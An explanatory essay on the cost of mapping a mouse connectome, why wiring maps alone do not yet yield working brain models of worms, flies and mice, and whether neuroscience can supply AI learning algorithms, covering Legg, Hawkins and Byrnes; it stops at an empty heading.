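In 2023 Wellcome, a British research charity, published an estimate of the cost and time needed to map a complete mouse connectome. As Schons reports it, imaging would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years. E11 Bio (2024) adapted the estimate and included $800 million for aligning and tracing the images.

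Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* gives about 100,000 person-years for proofreading a map of the mouse brain, or just under three hours per neuron. If every neuron took 40 hours, the total would rise to 1.4 million person-years. The 40-hour figure is for a type of neuron that is especially hard to trace, which could explain much of the difference.

Wages also affect the estimate. Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, while Zanichelli and colleagues assume outsourced proofreaders earning $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year. At that wage, 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion.

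Schons thinks it is now possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, which have all advanced since Wellcome's estimate. Later in the essay, he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, because the first project has to pay for the microscopes. His $100 million figure works out to about $1.40 per neuron for everything from preserving the tissue to checking the map.

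PATHFINDER alone would not reduce the cost that far, even if it lived up to its reported speed:

| Step | 2023 estimate | With proofreading 84 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | $800 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $83–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.35 billion |

Imaging alone would still cost two to three times Schons's whole $100 million budget. He therefore also needs cheap light microscopes to replace the electron microscopes, and much cheaper computing than E11 Bio allowed for. Proofreading must also become even cheaper. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years and cost $74 million even at $10 an hour.

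The three technologies also don't yet work together at anywhere near this scale. Expansion microscopy has produced maps detailed enough to trace every neuron, but only in very small samples, and barcodes reach only a minority of cells. PATHFINDER's 84-fold result comes from electron microscope images, so nobody knows whether it would do as well on expanded tissue. Schons doesn't need both barcodes and tracing software to succeed completely, since working barcodes might make up for weaker software, and excellent software might make barcodes unnecessary. But he does need at least one of them to work across a whole mouse brain.

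Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion is reasonable for the methods of 2023. The lower estimate of about $1 billion is plausible if PATHFINDER works as well on other mouse tissue. Schons's figure of $100 million is better understood as a target.

Both estimates assume that mapping will speed up. The largest finished connectome grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to about 166,700 in 2026, doubling every 4.4 years on average. At that rate, researchers would finish mapping a mouse brain around 2064 and a human brain around 2109. Even Wellcome's timetable is much faster, since a 17-year project that started in 2023 would finish in 2040. But two maps are a weak basis for a trend, and a single well-funded project could outpace it.

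## Why a wiring map does not yet give a working brain model

A finished connectome lists which neurons connect, but a simulation also has to calculate what happens along each connection. Allen and Greaves argued in 2011 that a wiring diagram would not be enough for this. Researchers have since built models from the wiring of worms and flies, and the results partly support that argument.

### What the map leaves out

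An electron microscope shows where neurons touch and how large each contact is. Modellers have to guess or separately measure most of the other things that determine how the network behaves:

- whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and how strongly
- which ion channels each neuron has in its membrane, which affect how easily it fires and how quickly it recovers
- which neuromodulators are present, since these can strengthen some connections and silence others
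- which chemicals neurons release outside their synapses, and which other cells detect them
- how synapses change with activity

Modellers usually estimate a connection's strength by counting its synapses. In *Connectomes*, a review of fly research, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) warn that these counts don't translate directly into functional strength.

The sign of a connection can be just as uncertain, even when researchers know which neurotransmitters a cell makes. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worm neuron called AFD, which has the molecular equipment to inhibit its partner AIY with the neurotransmitter glutamate. But AFD excites AIY, because it also signals with small proteins called neuropeptides. Some cells in the mammalian retina likewise release both an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter.

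### One diagram, four behaviours

Two neurons are enough to show why the missing details matter. Suppose neurons A and B each have a synapse onto the other. Time passes in steps, and each neuron fires at the next step if the input from its partner is above its threshold. A neuron with a negative threshold fires by itself unless its partner inhibits it. The table shows what happens if only A is firing at the start.

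| Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A | Threshold of A | Threshold of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A and B take turns firing for ever |
| +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | All activity stops after the first step |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | A keeps firing and B stays silent |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Each neuron fires for two steps, then rests for two |

These four circuits have the same wiring diagram, but they could serve as a memory, a relay that ignores weak signals, a switch and a pacemaker. A neuromodulator could also change a circuit's behaviour without changing its wiring. If it raised both thresholds in the memory circuit from 0.5 to 1.5, the activity would die out.

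The wiring map still narrows the problem by showing which neurons are not directly connected. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so there are about 91,000 possible direct connections from one neuron to another. Its roughly 7,000 synapses can account for at most 8% of these. A modeller with the map can set the rest to zero, but still has to find thousands of unknown values.

### The worm

*C. elegans* is the best test of whether a wiring map is enough to build a working brain model, because researchers have had its map since 1986 and any modern computer can handle its 302 neurons. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of it.

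OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm. Its volunteers have built software that models the worm's muscles and body moving through fluid, and other software that models its neurons at several levels of detail. They have not been able to derive the worm's full behaviour from its wiring.

Randi and colleagues measured how well the wiring predicts the worm's signals. They engineered worms so that each neuron became active when light of a certain colour hit it, and glowed when calcium rose inside it. They held each worm still, shone light on one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Every 30 seconds they moved to another neuron, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

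Tests on 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many pairs joined by a direct synapse reliably showed no response.

A signal can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues compared their measurements with a simulation of the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign from gene expression, and made standard assumptions about timing. Neuron pairs that were predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more than other pairs.

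Overall, though, the predictions were poor. Randi and colleagues scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average response, and got a value below zero.

They then fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, allowing only connections that were in the map. This improved the score, but agreement remained poor. So wrong guesses about strength and sign can't explain the whole failure, at least in a model with neurons this simple.

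Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal outside their synapses. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet several types of neuron that were predicted to stay quiet in the simulation responded strongly to it. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. The mutants' signals also matched the wiring somewhat better overall, but still poorly. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, some of them in less than a second.

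The experiment may exaggerate the gap between wiring and function. The genetic changes made the worms sluggish, and the same pair of neurons could respond differently from trial to trial. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which works well across a tiny worm but may be slower or weaker across a mammal's brain. If so, a human connectome might miss less of the fast signalling than a worm connectome does.

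The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But researchers can't repeat this experiment on a human brain. Stimulating all 86 billion neurons, one every 30 seconds, would take about 82,000 years.

Modellers can make simulated worms more realistic by fitting their models to recordings of neural activity. BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, connects 136 model neurons to a simulated body. The team adjusted the connections between the neurons until their activity resembled recordings from real worms, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food as a real one does. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* focuses on a smaller group of neurons that control crawling forwards and backwards. These models reproduce certain behaviours, but they depend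 on recordings as well as wiring.

### Predicting a fly's reflexes

Flies provide better evidence for the value of wiring maps. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the female fly map. They treated every neuron as a point neuron whose voltage leaks away over time. The voltage v of each neuron follows this equation:

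dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

V is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and T is a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The quantity g represents recent input from other neurons and fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When the neuron's voltage, v, reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v resets. After a short delay, g in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between them if the firing neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory.

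About 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire, because the voltage keeps leaking away. Shiu and colleagues did not train the model. Its only free parameter was the 0.275 millivolts, and they took all the other settings from earlier work.

To test the model, they activated the simulated taste neurons that detect sugar. In every run, the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the signal reached MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

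They also activated 106 cell types one at a time, both in the model and in living flies:

| | Proboscis moved in real flies | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 95% of the cell types. But most of them do not move the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 cell types that did cause movement and wrongly predicted movement for only one other. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the 106-type test, 84% did.

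Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracts flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. In a circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the group with 103 would strongly activate that cell. Shiu and colleagues think that other neurons cancel the second group's signal, which counting the direct synapses would not reveal.

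The mistakes also have plausible explanations. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a neuron that normally suppresses the response. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting one has no effect. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also omits hunger, gap junctions and learning.

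The simple fly model did well and the simulation of a much smaller worm did badly, but the tests were very different. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short pathways from a sense organ to a movement, and they warn that the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's whole head. A worm model might do better on a few well-chosen reflexes, and the fly model would probably do worse on thousands of random pairs.

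### Training a model of fly vision

Another way to fill in the missing values is to infer them from the circuit's function. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but they assumed that neurons of the same type behave identically. This left only 734 unknown values: two for each of the 64 cell types and one for each connection between types, with minor exceptions.

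They then trained the network with deep learning to work out how objects were moving in clips from an animated film. The training could adjust the 734 values but could not add connections. It used no recordings from flies, so the researchers could check the finished model against 26 earlier studies of real neurons.

They trained 50 models this way and focused on the ten that detected motion best. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light, and identified T4 and T5, the fly's well-known motion detectors. Models with the correct wiring but random values got the responses to light right but did poorly on the direction of motion, so both the map and the training were necessary.

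The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* overstates the match when it reports that the activity of all 50 models almost entirely matched the recordings. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. In some of the models it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the group with the correct preference and 5.316 for the group with the opposite one, a difference of less than 0.4%. So networks with identical wiring could do the same task almost equally well even when one of their main cell types did the opposite of what it does in a fly.

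Lappalainen and colleagues resolved much of this by keeping only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion. In those models, two other cell types also had the correct preferences. Measuring one part of a circuit can therefore reveal how other parts work.

This method will be harder to use on a whole brain. A model with two values for each of the 11,691 cell types in the male fly map would have more than 23,000 unknowns before counting any connections. Merging types did not work for Lappalainen and colleagues, whose predictions became poor when they put all excitatory cells into one group and all inhibitory cells into another. They also knew what their circuit was for, but nobody can describe the task of an entire brain precisely enough to train a model on it. Even the fly's visual system does much more than detect motion.

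### How many neurons researchers need to record

Researchers may not have to record every neuron if one measurement can settle several unknowns. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" network stood in for a real brain. The "student" network had the same wiring but not the teacher's values for individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the activity of the rest.

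Wiring alone was often not enough. But when Beiran and Litwin-Kumar added recordings from a small number of neurons, the student network predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons far better than chance. The same recordings did not work without the wiring. These results held for several kinds of network, including two that used real fly wiring, one from a larva's movement circuits and one from an adult's direction-sensing circuits.

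The number of neurons they had to record depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. If a million neurons all follow mixtures of 20 patterns, a student with the right wiring needs enough recordings to determine those 20 patterns, and it needs no more if another million neurons follow the same patterns. Researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

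This means that copying a large brain might require recording only a fraction of its neurons. The size of that fraction is unclear because nobody knows the dimensionality of a whole human brain's activity over a lifetime of different situations. Experiments in which an animal repeats one task probably reveal only a small part of it.

The student also had an advantage over a real brain modeller because it used the same kind of equations as the teacher and only had to find the right numbers. A modeller who leaves out neuropeptides has the wrong equations, and more recordings may not help. Even when Randi and colleagues fitted their worm model to the worm's measured signals, the agreement was poor.

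Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring also makes a network easier to reconstruct. They built artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its wiring and its task. When each neuron had 10% of its possible connections, the typical correlation between the activity of the original and the copy was 0.85. At 80% it fell to 0.38, because a denser network has more unknown connection strengths and more ways to do the same task. Brains are sparsely wired, which helps modellers. When the researchers also used rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Better measurements of synaptic strength might therefore be as useful as many more recordings.

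### Virtual flies and video games

In early March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that the body moved in a physics simulator. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had "uploaded" a fruit fly.

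Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It calls the fly a work in progress and credits earlier research, including the model by Lappalainen and colleagues. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the feeding model, has joined the company.

Even people sympathetic to uploading objected to the claim. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, wrote that he had told the company not to say it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the body when the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, the nerve cord contains the motor neurons that move the legs. If a model leaves it out, the programmers need some other way to turn brain activity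 into steps, and that substitute could be producing much of the walking.

In response, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body, and described the result in *The digital sphinx*. The worm's network learned to make the fly's body walk through reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a network to earn a higher score. Worms have no legs, so the realistic walking must have come from the training and the body model. In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton says researchers "need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work."

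The sphinx shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. It does not prove that Eon's model is wrong, and The Decoder describes Eon's approach as different from reinforcement learning. A better test of faithfulness is to silence a particular neuron in the model and in a living fly, and see whether both lose the same ability. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding. Carboncopies wants the field to agree on such standards before anyone claims success, and Zanichelli and colleagues call for tests of how models respond to controlled disturbances.

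The same problem is easier to see in video games. After researchers published the male fly map in September 2026, developer Alex Wormuth used its wiring to play the shooting game DOOM. According to the Italian technology site ilSoftware.it, his program turns the brightness and colour of the picture into signals for certain visual neurons, simulates the network, and converts the activity of other neurons into commands to move, turn or shoot. It also activates two dopamine neurons when the player takes damage, to test whether the network can learn to play better. Other developers have since connected the wiring to Super Mario 64 and Minecraft.

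The developers decided which neurons would trigger which game controls. A real fly has no neuron for firing a gun, so the game can't show whether the model uses the neuron assigned to that action correctly. Almost any network with varied activity would make the character do something. To find out whether the fly's wiring contributes anything, a developer would have to run the same program with shuffled connections and compare the scores. These demonstrations do show that an amateur can now easily simulate a whole fly connectome, which confirms that a lack of computing power isn't holding fly models back.

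### The mouse

No one has a whole-brain mouse model comparable to the fly models. Schons notes that models built from the mouse's biology cover only parts of the brain, such as a column of about 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The MICrONS sample of mouse cortex is the obvious place to try the methods that worked in flies, because the researchers recorded its neurons' activity before mapping their wiring. But most of that wiring is still unchecked, and many of the axons that carry signals to the sample's neurons start outside it.

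The most successful model of the MICrONS mouse therefore relies on recorded brain activity instead. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a large artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice as they watched videos. The network could then predict how each neuron would respond to new videos and to kinds of image that were not in its training data, such as patterns of moving dots. The researchers could also adapt it to another mouse with little extra data.

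Wang and colleagues' network made these predictions by learning the relationship between pictures and neural responses, not from the wiring, so it is a simulation of the visual cortex rather than an emulation. It is still very useful to connectome researchers, who can show it far more images than a living mouse could view, work out what each neuron responds to, and then check how neurons with similar responses connect.

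Some researchers have begun to use the mouse wiring itself. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes artificial networks whose layout and starting connections reflect data from nearly 12,000 neurons in the MICrONS sample. These networks did better than ordinary ones on decision-making tasks, which supports borrowing ideas from the brain. But the researchers trained them on the tasks, so the result doesn't show that the wiring would produce the right behaviour without training.

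Zanichelli and colleagues expect the shortage of recordings to get worse in larger animals. Researchers will probably map the wiring of bigger brains long before they can record most of the neurons in them. Modellers will then have to infer what neurons do from their shape, wiring and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. The protein labels used in expansion microscopy should help.

### Why plasticity is the hardest gap

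A modeller could in principle learn a synapse's strength from one very good measurement. A rule of plasticity describes how that strength changes, so learning the rule takes at least two measurements and a record of what happened between them. The methods that show synapses in the most detail destroy the brain, so they allow only one measurement.

Suppose a synapse starts with a strength of 0. Under one rule, it gains 1 whenever the neurons on both sides fire together. Under another, it gains 1 only if dopamine is also present. If the neurons fire together five times, always with dopamine, both rules give a strength of 5 and the same wiring map. If they then fire together without dopamine, the strength rises to 6 under the first rule but stays at 5 under the second, so the animal would learn from the event only under the first rule.

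With a light microscope and fluorescent labels, researchers can return to the same stretch of dendrite in a living animal for weeks and see the small bumps that carry synapses appear, grow or vanish. But they can follow only a tiny fraction of a brain's synapses this way, and the images are too coarse to show much of the machinery inside each one. Recordings of activity don't establish which rules govern how synapses change either, because even in a simple simulated network, many different plasticity rules can fit the same data.

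The fly models avoid the problem by leaving out plasticity. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, the synapses never change. Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted their model's synapses during training, but they did so to find missing values, and they don't claim that flies learn to see the same way.

A copy of a person's brain with fixed synapses might hold a short conversation, since some memory depends only on ongoing activity, but it could not form lasting memories or learn a new skill. This inability to learn matters even more to someone who wants to extract the brain's principles, as Kurzweil did, because his argument from the small size of the genome assumes that a machine can start with a short design and learn the rest.

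One way forward is to train some flies to fear a smell, leave others untrained, map all of them and look for consistent differences. This would take a fair number of flies, because individuals also differ for reasons unrelated to the training. Kyllmann and Keesey point out that only a handful of connectomes exist even for the worm, too few to show how wiring varies with age, experience or genes. At the recent cost of about $100 per neuron, mapping ten trained and ten untrained flies would cost about $330 million, or $3.3 million at the $1 per neuron that Schons's project forecasts for 2030.

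## Whether neuroscience can find the brain's learning algorithms

Extracting the brain's principles, as Kurzweil wanted to do, requires its rules of learning rather than a copy of someone's synapses. Better microscopes and recordings don't guarantee that scientists will find those rules, because they still have to work out an explanation from the measurements.

### Testing neuroscience on a computer chip

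An explanation of the brain is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscience's standard methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had already used microscope photographs of the chip to work out how its 3,510 transistors connect.

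This gave Jonas and Kording a complete connectome. They also knew exactly how a transistor behaves, so they could simulate the chip as it started up three games, which they treated as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording tested the chip in the same way. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it stuck on, and checked whether the machine could still draw the first frame of each game.

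| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game failed | 186 | 5% |
| Two games failed | 200 | 6% |
| All three games failed | 1,560 | 44% |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) Each of the 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds numbers, and presumably only that game needed that part of the circuit while starting up. A neuroscientist who found cells like these in an animal might wrongly conclude that they were specialised for one behaviour.

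Their other analyses also found real patterns that explained little:

- When they sorted the transistors by their connections, they found several apparent types, although the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched on most often when the last pixel drawn had a particular brightness, much as some neurons prefer certain images. The five they show have no direct role in setting brightness.
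- Average activity in parts of the chip rose and fell in rhythms that looked like brain waves. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- A test of whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future found some genuine routes for information and missed others.
- When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

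Even together, these results do not give the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording did not reach that explanation even with perfect data, which supports Linden's complaint that data and understanding grow at different rates. The experiment also supports Cannon, because the wiring and a description of one transistor were enough to simulate the chip faithfully without any of these analyses.

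One objection to comparing brains with chips is that brains are slower, do far more in parallel, and evolved without a plan. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising, but they argue that many of the differences ought to make the chip easier to understand, since it has a few thousand identical, predictable parts, while a human brain has hundreds of types of noisy neuron.

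That answer is convincing about size and noise, but less so about damage. A general-purpose chip uses the same few circuits for every game, whereas a stroke can take away a person's speech and leave much else intact. Jonas and Kording themselves say that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip. But Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a neat hierarchy of modules. If it doesn't, we may not be able to explain it even in the way we explain a chip.

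Jonas and Kording think better theories would have helped most. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. A researcher who already has a candidate algorithm can design an experiment to test it, which is much easier than discovering an algorithm from the activity it produces.

Jonas and Kording were also trying to explain a working machine rather than find a learning rule. Engineers know the learning rule of an artificial neural network exactly, because they wrote it, but they struggle to explain what the trained network does. Jonas and Kording take this as a warning that the brain may be hard to understand if it learns in a similar way. It is also mildly encouraging for anyone who only wants the learning rule, which might be far simpler than the adult brain it produces.

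### Shane Legg and the dopamine signal

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought around 2010 that AI had already supplied some of the missing theories. He was then at University College London's Gatsby unit, where neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers work together. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that the brain looked like a fairly sensible design for a human-level AI, and that its system for learning from reward used a type of temporal-difference learning.

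This is an algorithm for learning to predict rewards. The learner gives each situation a value V, its estimate of the reward still to come. After each step it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then moves its old estimate a little in the direction of δ. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a monkey gets juice worth 1, and γ is 1. The errors are:

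| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, no juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Juice is due | +1 | 0 | −1 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a light signals juice, the neurons fire at the light instead, and they go quiet if the juice doesn't come. Dayan was Legg's supervisor in 2009.

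Researchers told Legg that they would understand the brain's reward learning within ten years. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports a talk in which Legg explained that they were confident partly because experimenters could switch separate parts of the system on and off in genetically modified mice. Legg expected many groups to be working on brain-like designs for human-level AI by the early 2020s. In an Oxford seminar, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (Legg, 2010), he again argued that neuroscience offered useful hints to designers.

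Legg was much less hopeful about the cortex. He thought neuroscientists studying it would be of little use to AI for at least five years, and that detailed wiring maps would not be very enlightening by themselves. He guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill the cortex's role within ten years. In *The Teenies*, his predictions for the 2010s, he expected a rough sketch of how the brain works by 2020, but probably no good understanding of the cortex.

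These predictions have held up well, except that the experts were too confident about reward learning. In 2022, for example, a team at the University of California, San Francisco reported that dopamine signals in mice better fitted a rival theory, in which the animal works backwards from a reward to find its cause. Legg also gave 2025 as his most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as his average, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He could be so optimistic about AI while expecting so little from research on the cortex because he didn't think AI depended on that research.

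Legg said that hints from the brain shrink the space that designers have to search. Many people had told him that reinforcement learning was irrelevant to human-level AI, and the dopamine results were a good reason to ignore them. But those results didn't give AI a new algorithm, because the computer scientist Richard Sutton had already published temporal-difference learning in 1988, drawing on psychologists' studies of how animals learn.

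### What AI has borrowed

The convolutional network is the best example of a design that came from neuroscience. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle and place, and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modeled on the two kinds of cells. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989. In 2012 a much larger one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led many researchers to take up deep learning.

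A convolutional network uses the same connection strengths at every position in an image. Engineers added this sharing, which isn't possible for a brain's synapses. A detector that looks at patches of 3 by 3 pixels needs only nine strengths, even if it examines 40,000 positions. Without sharing, it would need 360,000 and would have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

Half a century passed between the discovery in cats that inspired convolutional networks and those networks' major success in AI. This is a reason to doubt that a new finding about the cortex would produce human-level AI within a few years. But much of the delay came from a lack of computing power and training images, and AI companies now have plenty of both.

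Recent advances have drawn less on neuroscience. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text. It updates its representation of each word with information from the other words, weighted by how relevant the network calculates them to be. The researchers called this "attention", but they developed it to translate well and run efficiently on parallel hardware, and didn't derive it from measurements of the brain.

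Backpropagation, which nearly all these networks use to learn, seems hard for a brain to carry out. Calculating how one connection affected the final error requires the strengths of the connections further along, but a synapse passes signals in one direction and has no obvious access to that information. Theorists have proposed rules that avoid the problem, such as sending the error back through fixed random connections, but that rule does much worse than backpropagation on difficult image tasks. The brain may use a better approximation of backpropagation or something quite different.

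Neuroscience has given AI the general idea of a network of simple units, one very successful network layout for vision, and some reasons to persist with reinforcement learning. AI researchers have not yet got from it a learning rule that works better than the ones engineers found themselves.

### One module, repeated

A simple learning rule would be more plausible if the whole cortex used it. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noted that the cortex looks much the same everywhere and suggested that every part performs the same basic operation. On this view, an area is visual or auditory mainly because of the input it receives.

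Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, popularised the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He argued that every part of the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. Legg recommended the book to beginners but found nothing very original in it. Hawkins later proposed that each of about 150,000 columns in the human cortex learns its own models of whole objects, and that the columns vote on what the person is perceiving. Kurzweil (2012) proposed a similar theory in *How to Create a Mind*, based on 300 million pattern recognisers of about 100 neurons each.

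Kurzweil counts 2,000 times as many modules in the cortex as Hawkins does, so they are not describing the same module. Seeing that the cortex has a repeating structure is easier than identifying the unit that repeats. Neither theory has produced software that competes with mainstream deep learning on large tasks.

Experiments on ferrets provide some of the best evidence that different areas of the cortex share a common operation. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex normally do. But their arrangement was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, which suggests that the area also had some properties of its own.

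Other evidence also counts against strict uniformity. The motor cortex has little or no visible fourth layer, while the primary visual cortex has a thick one. In 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute for Brain Science compared a visual area and a frontal area in mice. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron but differed in most of their excitatory types.

These differences show that pieces of cortex are not all identical, but they could still share a learning rule with different settings, just as engineers train networks of very different shapes with the same algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online essay, contrasts the idea of a general learning brain with the older theory that evolution equipped people with many special-purpose modules. Which theory is closer to the truth affects timing, because researchers would need one discovery to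 find a general rule but hundreds to work out hundreds of special modules.

### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, has made the most detailed recent case that a single discovery might be enough. He divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch, such as the cortex, and parts that hardly learn at all, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex starts out more or less random. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for reactions such as laughing, flinching and fleeing, and supply the drives and rewards that steer what the rest of the brain learns.

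In 2025 Byrnes argued that the cortex's learning algorithm is the main source of human intelligence and must be fairly simple. His reasons are:

- The cortex consists of some 100 million similar units, each with about six layers.
- The genome is small, as Kurzweil also pointed out.
- Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
- The same brain design that people had on the African savannah later invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared it for.

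He also points out how flexible the result is. A person can usually learn to operate a new remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without needing a new kind of brain. He expects one AI design to learn new jobs in the same way, without engineers collecting training data for each one.

Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to machine intelligence. He thinks their abilities come mostly from imitating human writing, so he expects them to have trouble going far beyond what people already know. Children who grow up without a language, by contrast, can create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did.

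Byrnes also thinks that language models cope badly with a large body of new, interconnected knowledge that isn't on the internet. He gives the example of Alice, who is in the middle of a long project. If a capable stranger could take over from her at any moment after a quick look at her notes, a language model could probably do the job too. But someone who has spent months building a company or a complicated piece of software has learned many ideas that depend on one another. A person absorbs these over weeks, while the model has to fit them into the limited text it can take in at once.

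Byrnes thinks that if a better algorithm exists, a small group could find it and progress would then be very fast. He guesses that researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to get from the first impressive results to an AI far beyond human ability. Once they had the main idea, they could also search the roughly 100,000 existing papers on details of the brain for anything they had missed. He estimates that such an AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which means between 2030 and 2050, but says it could take longer.

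### Objections to Byrnes

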